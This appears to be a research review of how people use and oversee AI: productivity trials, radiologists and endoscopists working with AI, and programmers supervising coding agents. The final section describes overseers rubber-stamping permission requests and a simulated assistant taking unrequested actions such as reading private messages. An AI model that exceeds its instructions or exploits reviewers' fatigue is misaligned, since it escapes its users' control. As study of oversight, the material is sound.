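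The developers caught many of the AI's mistakes. They accepted less than 44% of the code it generated, and most said they made major changes to what they accepted. But they had to spend time requesting and reading the code before they could reject it. If they had known beforehand which tasks the AI would fail at, they could have skipped those requests.

#### What has changed since

The trial's estimate of AI's effect is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. For those ten, AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18%, with a range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

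These figures probably understate the benefit, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and according to METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

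Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her 25 of 100 hours, or 25%. If she holds back 25 of the jobs that AI speeds up from the trial, it includes only 75 jobs, and AI saves 12.5 of 75 hours, or about 17%.

Asking people directly avoids this problem but brings back the one the first trial exposed. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on how METR phrased the question. Someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, and still think it wasn't worth two days of work.

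METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see public results from the work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

In the latest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants could not choose their work. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program with help from one of two Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two AI models, so it did not measure the speed-up over working without AI. But if switching to the newer model nearly doubles people's speed, the slowdown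 of early 2025 is a poor guide to the effect of such tools now.

Estimates for a whole company are harder to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. Its main finding, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

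None of this later work shows that developers have become better at judging their own speed-up. They now say AI helps them a lot, and they are probably right, but many of them also said so in early 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers METR studied.

### Who gained, and why

The three studies seem to disagree about AI, with a large gain, a moderate gain and a loss. But they differed in so many ways that the averages are hard to compare:

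| | Consultants | Support agents | Developers, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | GPT-4 | Assistant built on GPT-3 | Mostly Cursor with Claude |
| Who chose the tasks | Researchers and BCG | Customers | The developers |
| Average effect | Better and faster on shoe tasks, less accurate on the brand case | 15% more problems resolved per hour | 19% more time per job |
| Who did best with AI | Weaker consultants, on the shoe tasks | Novices | Less clear, but the slowdown was smaller on less familiar jobs |

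At least four things could explain why some people gained more than others: where the tasks lay relative to the boundary, how skilled people already were, how well they knew the tool, and who chose the work.

#### Where the tasks lay

The consultant experiment gives the clearest evidence that the task alone can decide whether AI helps. Similar people were randomly assigned to the shoe tasks or the brand case, and the tool was the same for both. The effect of AI was strongly positive on the shoe tasks but strongly negative on the brand case.

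The support study also shows that AI doesn't necessarily help most where it is most reliable. Agents saved about 10% of their time on the most common problems, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. The assistant had plenty of examples of the most common problems to draw on, but so did the agents, and both had few examples of the rarest. The developers were perhaps the least likely to benefit, since they knew their projects extremely well and much of the information the AI needed wasn't written down.

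#### How skilled people already were

AI affects novices and experts differently even when they use it in the same way. In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives the right answer to 75 customers in 100, while a novice working alone would help 60 and an expert 85. If both copy every suggestion without knowing where the assistant fails, the novice helps 15 more customers and the expert helps ten fewer. We would therefore expect novices to gain a lot whether they trust a fairly good tool blindly or use it wisely.

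This pattern appears in software too. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised output by 26% on average. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that the larger gains went to people with short tenure, so being new to a company's code may matter as much as being new to programming.

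The trial measured output, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI can raise such measures without making anyone more productive, for example if people split the same work into more pieces. They recruited only experienced developers for their own trial, so it doesn't show how novices would have done.

Skill might still help people resist an AI's mistakes. On the brand case, consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those who had been there longer. But that estimate combines consultants with and without AI, so the longer-serving ones may have been better at doubting GPT-4 or just better at solving the case.

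#### How well people knew the tool

These experiments offer little evidence that experience or brief training teaches people a tool's limits. Developers who had used Cursor before the METR trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and they showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The support agents followed more suggestions over the months, including agents whose work suffered. A short lesson in prompting did not reduce the consultants' mistakes on the brand case.

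The ten developers who took part in both METR trials went from a slowdown to a probable time saving. But their tools improved between the trials, and they could choose which jobs to submit, so the data don't show how much of the change came from what they had learned and how much from the new models.

People in all three studies had little means of learning from experience, so these results don't show that experience is useless. The consultants were never told the right answer, the developers never saw how long a job would have taken without AI, and the support agents could see how a chat ended but not how it would have gone with a different reply.

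#### Who chose the tasks

Workers' choices about which tasks to give an AI affect the result. In the support study, agents couldn't pick problems that suited the assistant, because customers went to whichever agent was free. In the consultant study, the researchers chose tasks because GPT-4 was good or bad at them. METR's developers chose their own tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, and later began to keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial.

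Those who held jobs back must have had some idea of where AI would save them time. That idea may have been accurate, but it couldn't be tested in the trial because those jobs were never included.

Outside trials, people can also change which tasks they do. Some developers told METR that they now took on different kinds of work to make use of the AI's strengths. Someone who does this may accurately report a very large speed-up even though the parts of her job that AI does badly take as long as before.

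### What an average gain leaves out

Employers usually learn how much faster people work with AI before they learn anything about errors. A large gain in speed doesn't mean that people are using the tool well, as a simple example shows.

Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and the worker always gets it right. With AI it takes half an hour, but the AI is wrong on ten jobs in every 100 and the worker doesn't check. Four people each do 100 jobs. One never uses AI, one always does, and two do ten jobs by hand. Of those two, one picks her ten at random, while the other knows exactly which ten the AI will get wrong. On average, these are their results:

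| | Hours worked | Jobs per hour | Wrong answers | Right answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses AI | 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always uses AI | 50 | 2.00 | 10 | 1.80 |
| Does ten random jobs by hand | 55 | 1.82 | 9 | 1.65 |
| Does the right ten by hand | 55 | 1.82 | 0 | 1.82 |

The person who trusts the AI blindly completes the most jobs per hour, while the person with perfect boundary knowledge ties with the one who chooses at random. When only right answers count, perfect knowledge beats blind trust by only 1.82 to 1.80. The difference matters when a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, as with a patient sent home without support. It also grows if someone else has to find and fix the mistakes, because the table doesn't include their time.

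Something similar may be happening in software companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but the firms' output didn't rise as much. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A firm that measured only how fast its developers wrote code would have missed this extra work. The records can't show how much of the extra reviewing was due to errors that the developers should have caught.

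A slowdown is equally ambiguous. The developers in METR's study lost time partly because they read the AI's code and rejected much of it. A team that merged all the code without reading it would have finished sooner and might have reported a productivity gain before the bugs appeared.

To find out what workers know about an AI's limits, researchers would need to give the same people some tasks the AI can do and some it can't, let them decide when to use it, and record in each case whether its output was right and whether they relied on it. The consultant experiment included both kinds of task but gave each person only one kind. The support and developer studies probably included both kinds, but nobody recorded which tasks were of which kind.

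## Radiologists and endoscopists: expertise with AI and its loss

Unlike the workplace experiments, radiology offers a record of how wrong the AI was on each case. In one experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, sometimes with an AI's help and sometimes without. The AI, CheXpert, gave the probability of each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a broken rib. Five senior chest radiologists had read the same X-rays, and the average of their opinions served as the right answer. Researchers have published three analyses of this experiment, but agreement between them doesn't count as replication because they share the same data.

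### Which radiologists AI helped

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the radiologists. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's, so someone who says 30% when the panel says 50% is off by 20 points. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The largest reduction in a radiologist's average error with AI was 1.4 points, and the largest increase was 1.3.

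Some of that spread is due to chance. Yu and colleagues corrected for it, then split the radiologists in half by how much AI had helped them. Errors fell by an average of 0.47 points in the upper half and rose by an average of 0.36 in the lower half. They then tried to predict who would benefit more, using three facts about each radiologist: whether they had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest imaging, or had used AI tools before. The radiologists they predicted would benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. None of the three facts predicted who would benefit when used on its own either.

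Each of those last two averages has a margin of about 0.3 points either way, so experience could still make a modest difference. The question about AI tools was also yes-or-no and covered any tool, so the answers provide little evidence about what people learn from months with one particular system.

Skill at reading X-rays without AI didn't reliably predict how much radiologists benefited from AI either. A common mistake is to measure skill and improvement on the same cases, which makes AI seem to help weak readers most. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases looks unskilled, and she will probably do better on the same cases next time, with or without AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the strong pattern disappeared.

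*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) qualifies this result using all 227 radiologists. Martin turned each probability into a yes or no and examined accuracy without AI together with calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched her accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI when calibration was held equal, and better-calibrated radiologists gained more when accuracy was held equal. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more in accuracy, roughly the same as the average gain from AI.

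People who know how often they are wrong would plausibly be better at deciding when to take advice, but the evidence is fragile. The link with calibration was no longer statistically clear when Martin used a finer measure of calibration, or when the analysis covered only 140 of the radiologists.

### How radiologists weighed the AI's opinion

In the experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, and only 48% of them improved. Their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve their accuracy.

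To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule. They described a radiologist's belief after seeing the AI's prediction as

log(odds after) = b · log(AI's evidence) + d · log(odds before).

The "AI's evidence" is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A perfect Bayesian has b = d = 1 and counts only evidence that is new to her. The best fit to the radiologists' behaviour had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and assumed that they treated all of the AI's evidence as new, even though it came from the same X-ray they had looked at.

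Take an invented case. One patient in ten has a certain condition, so the odds for an average patient are 10 to 90, or 0.11. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 20% (odds of 0.25). The AI says 40% (odds of 0.67), which is six times the odds for an average patient. What she should conclude depends on where the AI's 40% came from:

| | Her new estimate |
|---|---|
| Correct, if the AI only saw what she saw | 20% |
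| Correct, if all the AI's evidence is new | 60% |
| What the fitted model predicts she will say | 32% |

If she and the AI were both reacting to the same faint shadow, she should not change her estimate, and 32% is too high. If the AI picked up something she had missed, 32% is much too low. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still follow it when she shouldn't. Telling her to trust the AI more, or less, would correct one mistake and worsen the other, so she needs to know what the AI notices that she doesn't.

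The results fit this account. AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's evidence as new would have moved a radiologist's judgment in the wrong direction. In those cases, seeing the prediction made radiologists less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it would be better to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction.

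The experiment measured what radiologists reported with and without AI. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 were inferred by fitting a model to data from the 68 radiologists who read the same cases both ways. The model matches the pattern of gains and losses better than the alternatives Agarwal and colleagues tried, but it does not show what the radiologists were thinking. The AI gave only a probability, without marking the parts of the image it was based on, so radiologists could not easily tell whether it reflected evidence they had already considered.

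### Choosing overseers by credentials

Restricting this AI to senior radiologists or chest specialists would probably have gained an employer nothing. But the people who gain most from an AI are not necessarily those who perform best with it. In Yu and colleagues' analysis, radiologists who made smaller errors alone also made smaller errors with AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), which pools many studies, also reports that junior doctors performed worse with AI than senior ones, although this was clear only after adjusting for the type of scan. It therefore makes sense to choose overseers for their skill at the task, and it is better to measure that skill than to infer it from a job title.

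Radiologists' skill did not protect them from the AI's worst mistakes. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced their errors by 0.7 points on average when it was within 20 points of the panel, but increased them by 17 points when it was off by more than 80. The AI was this far off in only 371 assessments, but an overseer is there to catch such cases. All the radiologists had completed training that included figures on the AI's performance and 50 example X-rays with its output. The average does not show whether some of them resisted the bad predictions better than others.

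Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with the AI before deciding whether to provide it. Going by Martin's figures, this would take many cases. The improvement in accuracy varied from patient to patient with a standard deviation of about 9.4 percentage points. A trial with 60 patients would therefore measure one radiologist's average gain only to within about 2.4 points, while the average gain for the whole group was 0.5 points.

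Radiologists in ordinary practice also differ widely in how they use AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 of them as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

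The fall could mean that radiologists learned that the AI was usually right, or that they stopped looking so carefully. We can't tell which from agreement rates alone. But some radiologists reject half the flags, while others accept nearly all of them. Unless the two groups see very different patients, at least one is relying on the AI too much or too little.

### Colonoscopies without AI, before and after it arrived

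If radiologists did stop looking so carefully, they might also get worse at reading scans without help. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyze the same video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They compared roughly three months before the AI arrived with three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre,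 when people were still getting used to it.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which endoscopists found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The evidence is weaker than the centres' participation in a randomised trial might suggest. The trial randomised which patients had AI, but every endoscopist in the comparison used it. There was therefore no group of endoscopists who hadn't used AI to show what would have happened to detection anyway.

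#### Rival explanations

Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from the waiting list. If those patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen without any change in the endoscopists. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower detection, but also had more men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex but not for unrecorded differences.

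In comments collected by the Science Media Centre (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed to workload, noting that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But those figures cover only diagnostic procedures, some of which replaced screening, so the total workload may have grown much less.

The detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was also lower than before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or working conditions could have lowered detection both with and without AI, as could a loss of vigilance that the AI only partly made up for.

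The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's smaller drop could be chance. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, which can also make AI seem to help weak radiologists most.

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the endoscopists may have searched less thoroughly without losing skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue against other changes over time as the cause, saying that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to gain or lose much skill in a few months. That also makes it unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while AI was on, and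 suggest that doctors become less focused when they get used to its support.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a more benign possibility they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist who can rely on AI to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses that still need to be tested in proper trials.

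#### Later evidence

The closest thing to a rebuttal is a prospective Norwegian trial. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. These are the shares in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
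|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI use ended than before it began. The less experienced group did better with AI, much as novices did in customer support. Its unadjusted rate was still higher in the last phase than before AI, largely because the three endoscopists with the lowest initial rates did few of that phase's procedures. Adjusting for who did each colonoscopy almost eliminated the difference.

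Pedersen and colleagues point out that their endoscopists had stopped using AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other days. A loss of vigilance might therefore be real but temporary. Alternatively, AI may have made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegians even while it was on. If they paid little attention to it, it would have had little effect on their skills. The result is also compatible with a fall of about five points in the experienced group. The less experienced endoscopists had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss.

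A Japanese study, like the Polish one, tested endoscopists while they still had AI for some patients. It found no decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists over three years. In colonoscopies without AI, those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. This makes it harder to explain the Norwegian result by timing alone, though three years of ordinary learning could have masked some harm from AI.

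The most direct test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for months and then test everyone unaided. Neither study did this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), another review, calls the findings on colonoscopy inconsistent. On present evidence, a lasting loss of skill is possible but unproven, and a temporary drop in vigilance is somewhat more plausible.

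### How lost skill would hide an AI's errors

A decline in unaided detection would matter most obviously when the AI is off. It could also distort what an endoscopist believes about the AI when it is on, because she can see the mistake when the AI marks a harmless fold of tissue, but she learns that it missed a polyp only if she spots the polyp herself, or perhaps years later if the patient develops cancer.

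Suppose the AI misses a share m of all polyps, and she spots a share s of the ones it misses. If she also sees every polyp that it marks, its miss rate will appear to her to be

ms / (1 − m + ms).

Say there are 1,000 polyps and the AI misses 100. If an endoscopist spots 60 of the missed polyps, she knows of 960 in total and thinks the AI missed 6.3% of them. If her own detection slips and she spots only 40, she thinks it missed 4.3%. The AI seems to have improved, although it missed 10% both times. This may encourage her to search even less.

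She could also fail to notice an update that made the AI worse. If a new version misses 150 polyps and she now spots 40% of them, she will find 60 misses, as many as before. Her knowledge of where the AI fails could become less accurate too. If she has become worst at spotting flat polyps, she will stop seeing evidence that the AI misses them.

No study has yet measured this whole process, so the claim that overseers who lose skill also get worse at noticing the AI's errors is an inference from separate findings. Troya and colleagues measured eye movements, while the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies measured detection without AI and got conflicting results. In the game with videos of blood vessels, players who did better without the assistant rejected far more of its wrong answers, but that study compared different people and didn't track anyone losing skill. Researchers could test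 the inference by showing endoscopists recordings in which the AI misses known polyps, once before they start using the AI and again some months later, and asking each time how often and where it fails.

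## Programmers supervising coding agents

The AI in the colonoscopy studies only marked spots on a screen, but a coding agent reads files, writes code and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It works from a goal given in plain language, often taking many steps before it stops. The company that makes the agent can also record how people supervise it, which gives researchers far more data than a laboratory could. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code and so has a commercial interest in the results.

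### Two ways to supervise an agent

A programmer can approve each action. The agent pauses before it deletes a file or installs a package, shows her the command, and waits for her to allow or refuse it. Or she can let the agent run without asking for approval, watch what it does, and interrupt if something looks wrong.

Requiring approval lets a programmer stop a bad action before it has any effect, but she has to predict what a command will do from a line of text, and may have to do so dozens of times a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a programmer who felt that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Interrupting the agent while it works takes less effort, but she must be looking at the right moment, and some commands do their damage immediately. Knowing where the agent's competence ends would help with both methods, because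 she would know which requests to read closely and when to look up from her other work.

She also has to review the finished code, but she still needs to supervise the agent's actions, because an agent can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the code it hands over. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers about both kinds of checking. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the less careful reviewers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance may be sensible.

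Some programmers neither approve each step nor watch the agent work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, most of them experienced programmers, and found that they rarely monitored agents, instead giving them small tasks and checking the results. This approach may have become less common as agents took on longer jobs. In Wu and colleagues' survey, from August and September 2026, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

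### What changes as people gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code to study how supervision changes with experience. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking permission for anything (full auto-approval) in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

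Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check every action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also have developed better instincts for when to step in. If so, they have learned something about where the agent fails.

But interruptions could also rise without anyone's instincts improving. Suppose people interrupt 21% of turns when the agent runs freely and 1% when they approve each action, and that these rates never change. If the share of turns in which the agent runs freely grows from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate goes from

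0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

to

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%.

These rates are invented to fit the totals, and the real gap between them may be smaller. But if people interrupt more when they don't approve each action, some of the increase comes from the change of setting alone.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than spotting a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input. How often users intervene also depends on the model. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

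#### Falling attention, or different people

The growth in auto-approval might reflect justified trust or fatigue from reading requests, and developers report both. Of 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 57% said they were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and only 47.7% believed they read them carefully. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

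The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted to let it run from their first week. By default, Claude Code also required approval for each action at the time, so some new users may have been approving actions only because they hadn't yet changed the setting.

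Wu and colleagues had each developer rate how much freedom they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. This suggests that developers don't agree on which work is safe to hand over, because if they did, the kind of work would have explained more of the variation. Some of the remaining 70% could come from developers who each adjust to the task in their own way. The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show whether the developers already differed before they began using agents.

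Following the same people from their first session would help to separate these explanations, but researchers would also need to know which of the approved actions were mistakes. Rising approval could mean better judgement or less careful reading, as with the radiologists who came to accept more of an AI's flags.

### Whether long-standing users get better results

Anthropic (2026) also examined how experience with a tool relates to results, in the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use its models. The sample was a week of Claude conversations from February, covering all kinds of use. Coding made up about a third of those on the consumer website. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, and had Claude judge from each transcript whether the conversation had succeeded.

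The long-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. They also brought different tasks, so Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow type of task, such as valuing a company, and the gap fell to about 3 points. When Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation, the gap was about 4 points.

The technology news site The Decoder took this to mean that getting good results from AI is a skill that improves with practice. Anthropic considers that one possible explanation and gives two others. Early adopters may have been more technical to begin with, in which case the results reflect a difference between cohorts. People who got poor results may also have left before the six months were up, which would create survivorship bias.

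Survivorship alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 40%, so the average is 50%, and nobody improves. If 30 people from the less successful half give up within six months, the 70 who remain will average 54%. Adjusting for task, model and country would not remove this difference, because it comes from which people stay.

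Even if practice explains the 4 points, it isn't clear what people learned. They may have learned to write clearer requests or which tasks to avoid, although a comparison within the same type of task would show less of the second effect. Time since sign-up is also a weak measure of how much someone has used Claude.

### Expertise and success, both judged by a model

A larger difference appears when Anthropic sorts sessions by domain expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The method had three parts:

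1. A model read each transcript and rated the person's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely she gave directions, what she asked Claude to verify, and whether she tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct her.
2. A model also judged whether she had achieved what she set out to do.
3. To count as a "verified success", the session also needed at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, finished code saved to the project, or the person saying that the result was right.

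Expertise here belongs to the task. An experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without knowing how to program. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, and from people in the same broad type of occupation:

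| | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference was between novices and people with a working knowledge of the subject. Being a programmer by trade mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

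#### How the ratings could inflate the link

The model rated expertise from a transcript that also contained the outcome, so a person whose session went well may look more expert than she is. The same instructions could look vague if the agent kept failing.

The two measures also overlap. Asking Claude to run tests can raise the model's rating of a person's expertise, and it also makes a passing test more likely to appear in the transcript. Suppose that novices and experts both get the right result in 60% of sessions, but novices ask for tests in a quarter of sessions and experts in half. If passing tests were the only hard evidence, verified success would be 15% for novices and 30% for experts, even though both groups did equally well. Those figures are almost exactly what Anthropic found.

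This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gap in partial success doesn't depend on hard evidence, though a model still judged it from the same transcript. Novices were also more likely to end a troubled session without any code, and Claude Code automatically records whether any code changed. Anthropic reports that its ratings matched these records in the expected directions and agreed with a stronger model's ratings in most sessions. But the way a session ended could have swayed both models. A fairer test would measure people's knowledge before they start and check the finished work without looking at the conversation.

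Even then, the result would concern domain expertise and habits of checking, not knowledge of where the agent fails.

### Who stops a dangerous command

None of these records show how often people catch a bad action, because Anthropic doesn't know which actions were bad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment, run by a research vendor, in which the right answer was known. The vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

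Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an automated check rather than the user reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check allowed.

Testers also stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fading attention could explain the drop, but each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless the number of earlier requests was assigned at random, part of the drop could arise because people who approve everything without reading get through requests faster and may be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Wu and colleagues, writing three months later, still list falling attention over a session as a hypothesis to test.

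#### Why real programmers may do better

The testers' own code was not at risk, so some might have approved commands that they would refuse at work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment.

Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most Claude Code users. That doesn't suggest the counts are wrong, but 89% may be too optimistic for subtler mistakes, because the check is designed to block destructive actions and the experiment used clearly dangerous commands.

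People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked these seven actions 59.6% of the time.

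This task was easier than the testers' because the requests were in plain language, there were only 18, and more than a third were for something nobody had asked for, so participants were often reminded to pay attention. The actions were also partly a matter of taste, since 88% of participants were happy for the assistant to phone the airport. Together, the two experiments suggest that how well people review requests depends heavily on what the requests look like and how often one should be refused.

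Evidence from real usage supports this. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show that, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is more informative. A programmer can compare a plan with what she wants. If she rejects it, she has evidently read it, though she may prefer another approach rather than have found an error.

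Carefully reviewing an agent's plan before approving it does not verify the work that follows. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and saw little need to look at the intermediate steps.

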